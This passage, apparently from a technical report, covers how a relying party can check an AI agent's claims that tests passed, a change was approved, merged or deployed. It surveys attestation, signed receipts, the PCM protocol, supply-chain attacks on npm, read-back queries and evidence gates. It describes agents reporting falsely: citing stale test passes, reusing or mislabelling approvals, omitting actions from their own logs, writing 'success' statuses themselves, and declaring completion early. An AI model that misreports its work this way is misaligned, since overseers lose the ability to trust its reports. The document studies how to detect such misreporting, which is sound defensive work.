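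Attestation can also fail even when the processor works correctly. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes attested TLS, which is supposed to guarantee that an encrypted connection ends at the machine that produced the attestation report. Researchers tried seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, so anyone who sends secrets over it is exposed. The shop's test result is less vulnerable because it is part of what the processor signed, so the shop can check it no matter who delivers it.

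The shop's exposure to physical attacks depends largely on who owns the contractor's servers. If the contractor rents them from a large cloud company, the contractor's staff probably cannot open the machines, and the shop relies on the cloud company for physical security. If the servers are in the contractor's own office, the contractor could carry out the attacks itself. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says that during attestation, owners can identify the machines they control. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* proposes a protocol with two roots of trust, the chip's manufacturer and the operator of the data centre. This reduces the risk from a machine in an unknown location, but it requires trusting a data-centre operator again.

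### Proofs that do not depend on hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* of computation uses mathematics for the job that attestation gives to a processor. The contractor first publishes a commitment c to its model's weights w, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Like a digest, c fixes the weights without revealing them. The contractor then runs the model M on an input x, gets an output y, and produces a proof of this statement:

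there is a w such that c = Commit(w) and y = M(w, x).

To construct the proof, the contractor's software turns the computation into a very large set of equations and shows that it has values satisfying all of them. The verifier can check the proof without seeing w or running the model. If the contractor used different weights or changed y, finding a proof that the verifier accepts would be computationally infeasible.

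This removes the manufacturer, its firmware, its signing keys and the physical security of the server from the trusted computing base. Someone who opened the server might steal the weights, but could not prove a false result. The shop would still have to trust the mathematical assumptions behind the proof, the software that converts the model into equations, and its own verifier. Some proof systems also need a setup stage in which somebody must destroy secret values.

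The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. A conventional model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each *token*, the word or part of a word that it generates. A 500-token reply therefore involves about 4 trillion multiplications, and the proof has to account for all of them, which requires extra cryptographic work. A coding agent may write hundreds of such replies during one task. With attestation, by contrast, the processor signs a short digest however long the computation was.

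Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive and present TEEs as the efficient alternative. They don't quantify the overhead, and the two works they cite date from 2017 and 2024, so the efficiency gap may have narrowed. Sokolov regards the two methods as compatible because they fail in different ways. A proof shares some of attestation's limits. It can establish that a model produced y from x, but not that y is a good fix or that a web page included in x came from the site it names. Establishing the page's origin requires separate evidence, such as a notarized web response.

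The finance team wants to know whether the refund tests passed on 7c3e9a1, so it may not need a proof about the model. Calculating a few hundred refunds takes far fewer steps than running a language model, so proving that calculation should take much less computation. But the contractor would first have to put the refund function and its tests into a form that the proof system can handle.

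## Signatures from keys the agent does not hold

The finance team can have the tests run again if it doubts a result, but it can't check the agent's second claim, "approved", that way, because a person's decision happens once and leaves only a record. The team needs that record from a party that saw the decision, and a signature can show which party wrote it.

Suppose the team receives the statement "the payments reviewer approved 7c3e9a1" with a valid signature. The signature ties those exact bytes to a key, but as Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, it does not show that the statement is true or complete. The signer may have copied the approval from the agent's own message. Or the reviewer may have later withdrawn the approval, and the statement leaves that out. The team has to find out how the signer learned of the approval and who could have made it sign.

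### Four places to keep the key

Several projects now produce signed receipts that record what agents do, unlike the receipts that a log service returns. Figuera (2026) surveyed these projects in *Notarized Agents* and found that most keep the signing key with whoever runs the agent. The key can be kept in four places, and the choice determines who can sign a false receipt and who might detect it.

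| Where the key is | Who can sign a false record | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | The agent, or an attacker who controls it | Nobody who has only the receipt |
| In a mediator, a separate program that the agent's calls pass through | Whoever runs the mediator | Someone who compares its log with the records of the services the agent called |
| On the platform that hosts the agent | The platform's operator | A customer with records from outside the platform |
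| At the service that receives the agent's call | That service | Other services that took part in the same action |

In the Agent Passport System, the agent that performs an action also signs the receipt for it. Its designer chose this to address a different threat, but the receipt is still a self-report. Pipelock puts the key in a mediator that runs beside the agent. The agent cannot forge the mediator's signature, but the mediator covers only the calls that pass through it, and the company that runs the agent also runs the mediator. In Agent Receipts, an open specification, the agent platform signs the receipt.

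Whether a mediator or platform is good enough depends on whom the shop distrusts. If the shop runs the mediator and worries only about the agent, the mediator's signature is useful. If the shop buys the fix from a contractor that runs the mediator, the contractor's staff could make it sign a false approval.

The code host is best placed to sign "approved", because the reviewer enters the decision there. A mediator could at most sign that the agent asked the host about the review and received a particular answer.

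### Standard statements, short-lived keys and witnesses

A gate can check signed records from many sources if they share a format. *in-toto*, a framework for signed records of how software was made, defines one. An in-toto statement has three main parts:

- the *subject*, which identifies what the statement is about by its digest, here 7c3e9a1;
- the *predicate type*, which names the kind of claim, such as a code review;
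- the *predicate*, which gives the details, such as the reviewer, the decision and the time.

A standard envelope called DSSE holds the statement and its signature. The shop's gate should independently look up the commit it is about to release and check that it matches the statement's subject. Otherwise, an agent could submit a valid statement about a different commit.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, use this format to link a commit to the agent sessions behind it. In their design, a collector outside the agent's reach captures the session logs and a registry stores them. When someone makes the commit, the collector's software signs a statement that lists the digest of each log, the agent software used and the person responsible. If a tool later turns out to be malicious, an auditor can search for the sessions that used it and find the commits they affected.

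A session that never reached the collector will be missing from the statement, and the signature will still be valid. The gate must also block a change that has no statement. On GitHub, the check must then report a failure, because GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if it reports "skipped". Kainan and Hershman describe the design but do not report results from running it.

A long-lived signing key needs protection for as long as people trust it. *Sigstore*, a free signing service for software, uses keys that last only minutes.

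1. The signer's software creates a new key pair.
2. It proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, with a token from an identity provider. For a CI job, the CI platform provides the token, which names the repository and workflow.
3. Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to that identity.
4. The software signs the statement, a public log records the signature, and the software discards the private key.

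Anyone verifying the signature can then check whether a particular repository's release workflow made it, without keeping a list of keys. Little is left to steal afterwards, but anyone who obtains the token while it is valid can sign as the workflow.

The log's operator could still keep two versions of the log and show the finance team an approval that it hides from the reviewer. *Witnesses* make this detectable. A witness remembers the log states it has seen and countersigns a new state only if that state is consistent with all of them. If the team requires these countersignatures, the operator can't maintain two histories without the witnesses' help, so the witnesses have to be independent of the operator. In the prototype from *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026), the log and the witness had different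 keys but the same administrator. Making the witness independent is left to whoever deploys the system.

The IETF has published the SCITT architecture as a standard, RFC 9943, with a companion, RFC 9942, for the receipts its logs return. But as Ghosh (2026) notes in *PCM*, SCITT has no rule for which logged statements support which claims. To support the refund fix, an agent could cite a genuine log record that the reviewer approved a change to the help pages. Alshammari and Bahsi describe a similar limit for messages between organisations. A log entry does not show that the recipient got the message, so they require the recipient's own signature.

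### Messages that carry their evidence

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), supplies the missing rules for requests that agents send to each other. In its main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81 and says that Alice, a person at the company, approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. A's own signature would not help, because B would still have only A's word that Alice approved the refund.

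In PCM, no agent holds a signing key. A separate service, the *attesting signer*, decides whether to allow each of A's tool calls and records it in an append-only log. The signer labels the record T1 if A ran the call and reported the result itself, or T2 if an executor outside A ran the call and reported directly to the signer. The label depends on who reported, so A cannot get a T2 label by writing "T2" in its report.

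The receiver checks every claim against the attached records and reaches one of three results.

| Result | When it applies | Example for "tests passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | Valid records from someone other than the agent establish the claim | An executor ran exactly this test command, and it succeeded |
| Unproven | The evidence is missing, comes only from the agent or leaves the matter open | The agent ran the tests and reported a pass |
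| Failed | The claim is malformed, the evidence is invalid or no record supports the claim | An executor ran the tests, and they failed |

PCM covers four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a certain web host, and that it wrote a certain file. Each has strict rules. For example, a test claim based on `pytest || true` fails even with a genuine T2 record, because that command exits successfully whether or not the tests pass. A proven test claim still shows only that one command succeeded, so the receiver has to decide which commands run tests that matter.

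Alice's approval reaches B as follows.

1. A asks the signer for a *grant*, in this case permission to request refunds of at most $200 on order 81 for one hour. The signer records the exact terms and decides that a person must approve them.
2. The signer puts the request to Alice and records her answer. It accepts answers only from people it has authenticated and whose names are in its configuration, so A cannot approve its own request.
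3. The signer issues the grant.
4. A writes its message to B and attaches the grant and three log records: the signer's decision, the request to Alice and her answer. The signer checks that the message really comes from A, adds the time and a nonce, and signs everything.
5. B's verifier checks the signatures, confirms that the message is addressed to B and is not a repeat, and compares the $120 and the order number with the grant.
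6. The verifier confirms that the three records are in the log, that they refer to one another and that they led to this grant. The approval is then proven.

B needs all three records because agents name their own calls. An early draft of PCM required only Alice's answer, so A could have asked to read a file, named that call "refund-81-approved", got Alice to approve it, and told B that she had approved the refund. With all three records, B can trace her answer back to the original call and see what she approved.

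An agent could also reuse a real approval, for example by citing Alice's consent to a $5 refund when it asks for $50. Ghosh first left the receiver to compare the approval with the request, but tests showed that a receiver that looked only at the overall verdict would pay. The sender can now ask the verifier to check that the approval covers the request, and B can require this check. For the shop, the verifier would compare the commit the reviewer approved with the one the agent wants to merge, so approval of an earlier version would not count.

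If Alice allows A to pass the grant on, A can request another grant for a helper agent, but only a narrower one. Let C be the limits in A's grant, C′ the limits in the helper's, and Sat(C) the set of requests that satisfy C. The signer requires that each limit in C follow from some limit in C′ on the same field. Any request that satisfies C′ must then satisfy every limit in C, so

Sat(C′) ⊆ Sat(C).

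The same holds for a chain of any length. If A's grant contains the conditions "amount ≤ $200" and "order = 81", the helper's grant may lower the amount to $150 but must keep "order = 81", because dropping it would permit refunds on any order. B's verifier repeats this check in case the signer made a mistake. It rejected all 11 grants that Ghosh signed improperly to imitate a faulty signer.

Grants limit what a manipulated agent can do, but it can still make bad requests within those limits. The limits apply to each request separately, so B still has to make sure it doesn't refund the same order twice. Nobody can revoke a grant early, so the signer makes each original grant expire within 24 hours.

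### How many lies PCM accepted

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, in which programs ran tests, fetched web pages, wrote files and asked for approvals. Of these, 712 were lies. Some made false claims, while others used forged or borrowed evidence, replayed old messages, or exceeded a grant. Ghosh labelled each message by what had happened in the run, not by a verifier's answer.

PCM rejected 626 lies, flagged 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%). All 10 used stale evidence. In five, a test suite passed, the code changed, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice and the sender cited the first version. The records were genuine, and PCM's claims cover only whether something happened, not whether it still holds.

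Ghosh compared PCM with plain A2A (Google's protocol for messages between agents) and with models of six deployed protocols. The table also includes a receiver that checks only the PCM signer's signature on the message, and one that combines three of the deployed protocols.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| A signed description of the sending agent (A2A Agent Card) | 712 |
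| The sender's signature and the addressee (uAgents) | 702 |
| The sender's signature on a web request, with replay checks (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Only the PCM signer's signature on the message | 643 |
| That the cited records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed authority for a purchase (Mastercard Verifiable Intent) | 509 |
| Signed authority for a purchase (AP2) | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 |
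| The full PCM rules | 10 |

In most of these protocols, the sender signs its own messages, including false ones. The PCM signer also doesn't check whether a message's claims are true before signing it, so its signature alone catches few lies. SCITT caught forged records but not genuine records attached to the wrong claim. The two payment protocols caught most lies about approvals, but they carry no evidence about tests, hosts or files and accepted all 450 lies on those subjects.

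The comparison favours PCM in several ways. Ghosh designed PCM, the benchmark and the list of lies. Ghosh also modelled the six deployed protocols from their specifications, not their software, and added them after seeing PCM's results. Many lies involve grants or log records, which plain A2A doesn't have and so can't check. An earlier version of PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, 13 of them for reasons other than stale evidence. Ghosh fixed those faults and reran the test on mostly the same messages, so a new set of lies might produce a worse score.

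The 1.4% figure also depends on the mix of lies, so it does not predict how often PCM would fail in use. Stale passes may be common for coding agents, which often make one more edit after testing. If most of an agent's false claims were stale passes, PCM would catch a much smaller share. Ghosh proposes ways to tie a result to the current state of the code, but PCM does not yet include them.

PCM failed two of the four standards that Ghosh had set beforehand. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had outside evidence, and it proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). For the two claims it missed, an agent had reached a web host that returned "page not found", which the executor recorded as an error. PCM met the other two. It left unproven all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's word, and two separately written verifiers gave the same result for every message.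 The typical check took about a millisecond, but an honest sender has to wait about a second for the signed log state that covers its records.

### When the receiving service signs

PCM still depends on a signer that the agent's own side may run. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service that receives the agent's call signs a receipt instead. Sello is meant to protect the agent's owner even if an attacker controls both the agent and the company running it.

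The agent presents an access token when it calls a service. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting a different key. After acting on the call or refusing it, the service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and digests of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and adds it to a public log with witnesses. The owner later searches the log for a digest of the token, then checks and decrypts the matching receipts.

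In the shop's case, the code host could sign a receipt for the agent's merge request. Sello records agents' calls, so it would not automatically cover the reviewer's approval, because a person enters it. The host would have to sign its review record separately.

The cryptography is fast. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach a real public log. The main obstacle to adoption, which Figuera puts at zero today, is that services have little reason to take part. A service could also collude with the agent's operator. Figuera's partial answer is that a real action often involves several services, so a receipt that no other service can corroborate looks suspicious.

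### Who delegated the work

Suppose the shop's agent passes part of the fix to a contractor's agent. If the result causes harm, the shop may need to know which company released the code and whether its own agent had asked for it. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) answer these questions with separate evidence. They trust the software that hosts each agent to sign a digest of what the agent releases. A second record shows who delegated the task.

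The simplest delegation record contains the contractor's signature and a digest of the shop's earlier record. A thief who steals the contractor's key can compute the digest of any visible shop record and falsely claim that the shop delegated the work. Liu and Yu prevent this by requiring both companies to sign the link, so the thief would also need the shop's key. The signed text includes the digest of the shop's record and the details of the contractor's record, including its output.

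In a live test on one computer, with a real language model, all 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification. The system rejected a claim signed only with the stolen child key. Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without evidence. In another test, the verifier rejected all 27,000 altered records. Liu and Yu treat that as a check that their software follows the rules, not a measure of security against new attacks.

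The shop has to be online to countersign, and if it refuses or times out, the delegation fails. The scheme gives no protection if a thief has both keys. It also doesn't establish that the work is good, because the hosting software will sign harmful code like any other output.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Attackers exploited this limit twice in 2026, in packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. On 11 May, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes widely used programming libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. The malicious code was a worm that spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the TanStack packages got valid provenance.

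1. The attacker opened a pull request, and a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger ran its code with the repository's own privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a shared cache, which TanStack's release job later loaded.
3. Inside the release job, the malicious code read the identity token from memory. It used the token to obtain a signature through Sigstore and publish the packages.

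The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the main branch. A customer who checked that the packages came from the expected workflow would have accepted them. But the signature did not prove that the workflow had run only TanStack's code. Several reports said the packages met SLSA's Build L3, but npm's provenance reaches only L2 and so lacks the isolation that L3 requires.

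SLSA describes evidence outside the signature that would have helped detect the attack. Both release runs failed because the workflow's tests found a problem, but by then the malicious code had already published the packages. An alarm for any package from a failed run could have caught the attack within minutes. An independent rebuild would not have used the poisoned cache, so comparing its files with the published ones could also have exposed the attack.

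Three weeks later, attackers published malicious versions of Red Hat packages without stealing anything from a release job's memory. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), they used a GitHub account they had compromised through a malicious extension for the VS Code editor. Unit 42, a security research group, says that the account belonged to a Red Hat employee and that the attackers' commits bypassed code review.

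SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* explains why the signatures were still valid. npm accepted packages from a particular repository and workflow filename, but it did not check the branch. The attackers created temporary branches and replaced the workflow there with one that published their packages. They released 96 versions of 32 packages, all with valid provenance. Red Hat said it had not released its cloud console, the product that uses these libraries, during the attack.

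In the Red Hat case, the provenance correctly showed which pipeline had built the packages, but it couldn't show that the code was "approved", because nobody had reviewed it. A customer would have needed separate evidence of review. SLSA now has source requirements for recording whether a commit met the project's review rules and who was involved. The shop could require both a build statement and a review statement for 7c3e9a1, so that an attacker who controlled the pipeline would still have to get past the review.

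### Stolen keys and missing records

An attacker can do more with a stolen long-lived signing key than with a stolen token that expires in minutes. In PCM, one key signs the log's states, the messages and the grants, so whoever steals it can forge an approval from Alice and a matching grant. If B requires witnesses, they can expose a forged log, but they do not countersign messages or grants. After a leak, B has to stop trusting the key and treat everything it has accepted since the leak as unverified. Ghosh plans a separate key for messages and grants.

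B may not know which signatures came before the theft, because a thief can write any date into a forged record. Figuera therefore uses the time when the log added each receipt. If a service announces that its key is invalid from 1 June, owners reject receipts logged on or after that date, whatever date the receipts contain. Earlier receipts stay valid. If the theft took place on 28 May, forgeries logged from 28 to 31 May will still pass unless the service moves the date back.

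Missing records are harder to detect than forged ones. An agent can act through a service that issues no receipts, and the owner will see no record of it. A log operator can return only 10 of 20 matching receipts, and all 10 will pass their checks. Figuera suggests publishing receipts to several logs, or downloading a whole log and searching it locally.

In PCM, the sender chooses which records to attach. If the payments reviewer approved 7c3e9a1 at 14:00 and withdrew the approval at 14:10, the agent can attach the first record and leave out the second. The signature, the inclusion proof and the link to the commit will all be valid. The finance team has to ask the code host whether the approval still stands.

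## Asking the service that holds the outcome

The finance team can also ask the code host about the merge. The code host stores the main branch, so the claim "merged" is true only if the change is on that branch. The agent's log shows only which command the agent ran and what it wrote afterwards. If the log doesn't match the branch, the next release will still be built from the branch.

*Provider state* is the current record at the service that holds the outcome. GitHub's record of a pull request includes its number, whether it is open or closed, the digest of the latest proposed commit and the time of the merge. A script can check that the merged pull request proposed 7c3e9a1 and not an earlier version. Some teams use *squash merging*, which combines a pull request's commits into one new commit. The main branch then never contains 7c3e9a1, so the script has to find the new commit and compare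 the files.

To check the claim "deployed", the finance team needs the record of the cloud platform, which runs the machines. The code host's deployment records are not enough. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployments* describes a deployment as a request to release a particular commit. Another system carries out the release and sends back a status such as "success", and GitHub never accesses the servers. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployment statuses*, anyone with push access can create such a status. Unless the shop has limited its agent's access token, the agent could write "success" itself, and that entry would be a self-report even though it is stored on GitHub's servers.

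A useful test is whether the agent could change the record without changing the outcome. For example, an agent can attach the word "success" to a release that never happened, but it can't make the main branch contain a fix without merging it.

### From a request to a lasting effect

"Deployed" can refer to several stages of a release, and each needs its own evidence.

| Stage | For the refund fix | Where to look |
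|---|---|---|
| Request sent | The release command left the agent's machine | A log at the edge of that machine |
| Request accepted | The cloud platform put the release in its queue | The platform's reply |
| Effect occurred | The machines serving customers started a build of 7c3e9a1 | The platform's deployment record |
| Effect still in place | They are running that build now | A new query to the platform |

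*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) draws similar distinctions for instructions that stop or restrict an agent. It treats an intermediary's reply of "accepted" or "queued" as evidence about the intermediary only. It also requires separate evidence for each target, so if four machines serve the shop's customers, finding the new version on one of them does not establish that it is "deployed". Abak is an independent researcher, and the draft is a work in progress that the IETF has not adopted as a standard.

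A timeout can leave it unclear which stage a request reached. gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs, returns the error "deadline exceeded" when a reply takes too long. gRPC's *Status Codes* warns that a caller may get this error even if the operation succeeded, because the reply may have arrived late. If the agent's release command times out, the correct result is "unknown", because the request may have been lost on the way, the release may have failed, or the new code may already be live.

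Retrying an action can make things worse, so it is safer to look up the state first. Releasing the same commit twice is probably harmless, but sending the same refund twice costs the shop money. A missing acknowledgement doesn't show whether the action happened, since the cause can be a lost message, a slow reply or a failed logging system. Abak would have the waiting system record that the deadline passed without an acknowledgement, and conclude nothing more.

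An agent can still report completion too early even if it queries the system first. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) classifies 21 false reports of completion from one experiment, in which a system had 30 seconds to reach the required state. The agent had queried the system at least once before reporting in 20 of these cases. In five of the 21, the system reached the required state only after the deadline. The paper's remedy is a gate that accepts a report only when the observed state supports it. A task that times out before reaching the required state ends as "unverified".

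### A sound read-back

A *read-back* is a query the relying party makes after an action to learn the provider's current state. For the refund fix, the finance team's script could perform one as follows.

1. It logs in with its own credential. Permission to read is enough, and the agent should have no access to the credential or to the machine where the script runs.
2. It names the exact object, which means the repository, the pull request number, the full digest behind 7c3e9a1 and the production environment. A query for "the latest deployment" might return someone else's change or a release to a test environment.
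3. It uses a fixed parser, a piece of ordinary code that extracts named fields and compares them with expected values. A pull request's record also contains its title and description, which the agent may have written. A language model reading the whole record could follow an instruction in that text.
4. It records the time of the answer, because the state can change a minute later.
5. It treats a missing answer as unknown and keeps refunds paused.

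The last step matters because a provider can return nothing even when the object exists. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) describes an incident on 27 April in which an overloaded search system stopped returning results. Parts of the website showed empty lists, although GitHub had lost no data and its APIs still worked. A script that read those pages could have wrongly reported that the shop's pull request did not exist. GitHub also routinely deletes past deployment statuses after 90 days, keeping only the current one.

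*StateAct* (2026) applies the same caution to agents that operate a computer through its screen and programs. When the agent says it has finished, a separate checker gets the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or reasoning. The checker has to find the file or database named in the instruction, and it rejects the work if the only support is in a side file that the agent created. For the shop, a file called `deployed.txt` in the agent's folder would be such a side file.

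Suppose the agent queries the platform itself and pastes the reply into its report. The reply may be real, but the finance team has only the agent's copy. The agent could have changed a field, asked about the test environment or pasted yesterday's answer. A response relayed by the agent is therefore still a self-report, even if every word came from the provider. The team can still take the deployment number from it and query the platform directly.

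### When no single record holds the outcome

Some outcomes depend on the state of several systems. In a computer network, each router, a device that forwards traffic, has its own settings and record of its neighbours. An agent may configure one router correctly while the router at the other end of the link ignores it.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built EvidenceNet, a system in which several agents each control one router and none may declare the job complete. The system instead works from a *completion contract*, which lists the properties the network must have and the observations that would establish each one. The smallest required observation is an *observation atom*, which specifies the router to query, the exact command, a parser with a success condition, and a rule for how long the answer stays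 valid. Establishing that two routers recognise each other as neighbours takes two atoms, one for each router.

After the agents have made their changes, trusted software runs every query in the contract. A component called the *evidence broker* turns each answer into a record of the router, the command, the full output and its digest, the time and the current *epoch*. The epoch is a counter that goes up whenever a configuration command succeeds. Evidence from an earlier epoch is stale, so the system has to collect it again. Only the broker can issue these records, so agents cannot create them.

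A gate then accepts the work only if this condition holds, where o ranges over the atoms:

C ∧ X ∧ V ∧ (B_o ∧ F_o ∧ Q_o ∧ S_o for every o)

C means that every atom has a usable record, and X means that the records agree with one another where the contract requires it. For each atom, B checks that the record has the right source, command and digest, F checks that the record is current, and Q checks that the output meets the condition for success. A verifier, which is a language model that reads all the evidence, provides V, its overall recommendation, and S, its judgement on a single atom. Because all these conditions must hold, the model can block acceptance but cannot override a failed check.

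Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 sequences of router commands that agents had produced, using real routing software in small test networks. A separate evaluator found that 32 of the resulting networks met every requirement and 13 did not. EvidenceNet accepted all 32 and rejected all 13. A baseline that was given only the commands and their immediate results, without the state of the network after the changes, accepted none of the 45. The comparison therefore measures the value of checking the resulting network, but it doesn't isolate the value of EvidenceNet's particular way of judging it.

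A second experiment varied the evidence. The alternative here was a judge that considered only whether the content of the records looked satisfactory.

| Evidence | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine and current | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Swapped for another record | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault broke the network | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
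| Collected after the fault | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

EvidenceNet made the same decisions with its verifier switched off, so the verifier added nothing to the fixed checks. In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted one visible defect in each of 24 sets of evidence, such as an outdated snapshot or a monitoring summary presented as raw output. The gate's fixed rules did not cover these defects. As the verifier, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each accepted all 24 every time. A short set of rules written for the four kinds of defect caught them all, though it would catch nothing else. This is a good reason for the shop to use a fixed parser wherever it can state in advance what a correct answer looks like.

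The evidence also helped agents fix faults. All nine faulty runs recovered with one round of repair, compared with none without it. However, the agents sent commands to all three routers when only one was at fault.

EvidenceNet assumes that the routers report their own state accurately and that nobody changes them by other means. It also queries them one after another, so the answers don't describe a single moment. If the contract omits a requirement, the gate can accept a network that doesn't meet it.

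### Four emails and three logs

Comparing an agent's log with the records of other services can also confirm or refute a claim about many actions at once. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends.

Nobody can check this statement as it stands. Zhao and colleagues require a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The firm's narrower claim is then that, in March, every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a person must approve a grant for each such email before it is sent, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's digest.

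Three logs are relevant to this claim. The agent writes one, the *authorization server* that issues the grants writes another, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through writes the third.

| Email | Agent's log | Other records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | The server shows that a user approved this grant, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later | Met the policy |
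| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the chat window but no grant | The gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no matching grant | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks the identifier for matching records | The firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

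The single violation, tx-23, contradicts the claim for the whole of March. Zhao and colleagues note that the finding does not rule out that the user clicked "confirm". But the agent's own interface recorded that click, and the policy requires a grant from the server. It would be a mistake to call tx-31 a violation, because the missing grant might be a gap in either the records or the approvals.

The agent's log is signed, each entry contains a digest of the one before, and all the checks pass, but the log omits the fourth email. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment called *Hearsay*, in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that agent software kept about itself. Linking the entries by digest exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

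Zhao and colleagues also prove that an agent's own records can never establish a claim of this kind. For any history in which the claim is true and the agent's log is in order, there is a possible second history that differs only by one extra email, which nobody approved and the agent didn't log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both histories, and "supported" would be wrong for the second. A rule that is never wrong can therefore return "supported" only if it also uses an independent record that would have shown the extra email. Refuting the claim is easier, because one recorded violation is enough, provided the log of grants is complete.

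If the shop claimed that a person had approved every release in March, it would likewise need the full list of releases from the cloud platform, not from the agent, and would have to match each release to a review at the code host. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real records.

### Notarized web responses

The relying party can't always query the provider. Suppose the shop's contractor runs the refund service in its own cloud account and won't give the shop a login. The contractor can forward the platform's reply, but the shop can't check it. TLS, the encryption on the connection, assures only the contractor that the reply came from the platform. The contractor and the platform share the keys that protect their messages, so the contractor could produce a convincing fake.

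A *notarized web response*, or Web Proof, brings in a third party.

1. The contractor's computer and an independent notary set up the TLS connection together. Neither can complete it alone, and the platform needs no changes.
2. The contractor sends its query and reads the reply. The notary learns the contents of neither.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The contractor shows the shop the parts that matter, such as the version now running, and hides the rest, such as its password. The shop checks those parts against the notary's signature and the platform's public key.

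*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to authenticate the output of agents whose host may be dishonest. The host, meaning whoever runs the agent, could substitute another model or write the agent's messages itself. The paper's framework, VET, gives each agent an identity document that lists its model, its tools and how to verify each.

VET defines authenticity in terms of a *trace* τ, the sequence of an agent's outputs and tool calls in one run. The set of authentic messages for an agent 𝒜 is

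L = {m : some valid trace τ of 𝒜 contains m as an output or as the input to a tool}.

The host supplies a message m with a proof π, and a verifier accepts or rejects the pair. The scheme is *complete* if the verifier accepts every honest proof. It is *sound* if, for every attacker H with realistic computing power,

Pr[H produces (m, π) with m ∉ L, and the verifier accepts] ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ sets the strength of the cryptography, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as λ grows. Grigor and colleagues show that sound proofs for the model and for each tool combine into a sound proof for the whole agent. The combined proof holds only against attackers that every component method can withstand.

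An authentic message can still be false. If the agent wrote "deployed" when it had deployed nothing, VET would correctly confirm that the agent wrote it. The shop would learn more from the cloud platform's notarized reply.

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay with short requests to five language models. The table also includes a *TEE proxy*, a relay inside protected hardware that forwards each request and attests to the reply.

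| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarized, 1st call | Notarized, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

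The delay grows because each call to a model sends the whole conversation again, and notarizing takes longer when there is more data. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically under three times a direct call, but four of the five models exceed that by the 32nd call. The contractor needs only one short reply from its cloud platform, so its delay should be close to that of the first call. The proxy is faster, but it handles the request unencrypted, so the contractor would have to trust the hardware with its password.

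A notary that colludes with the contractor could sign a false exchange. Running the notary in protected hardware reduces this risk, and it raised the time for a 32-call session only from 136 to 152 seconds. VET also does not guarantee that a proof is recent, so the contractor could present last week's reply, or query several times and show only the most favorable reply. The proof shows only what the platform replied, so relying on it assumes that the reply was correct.

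### When the agent can change the record

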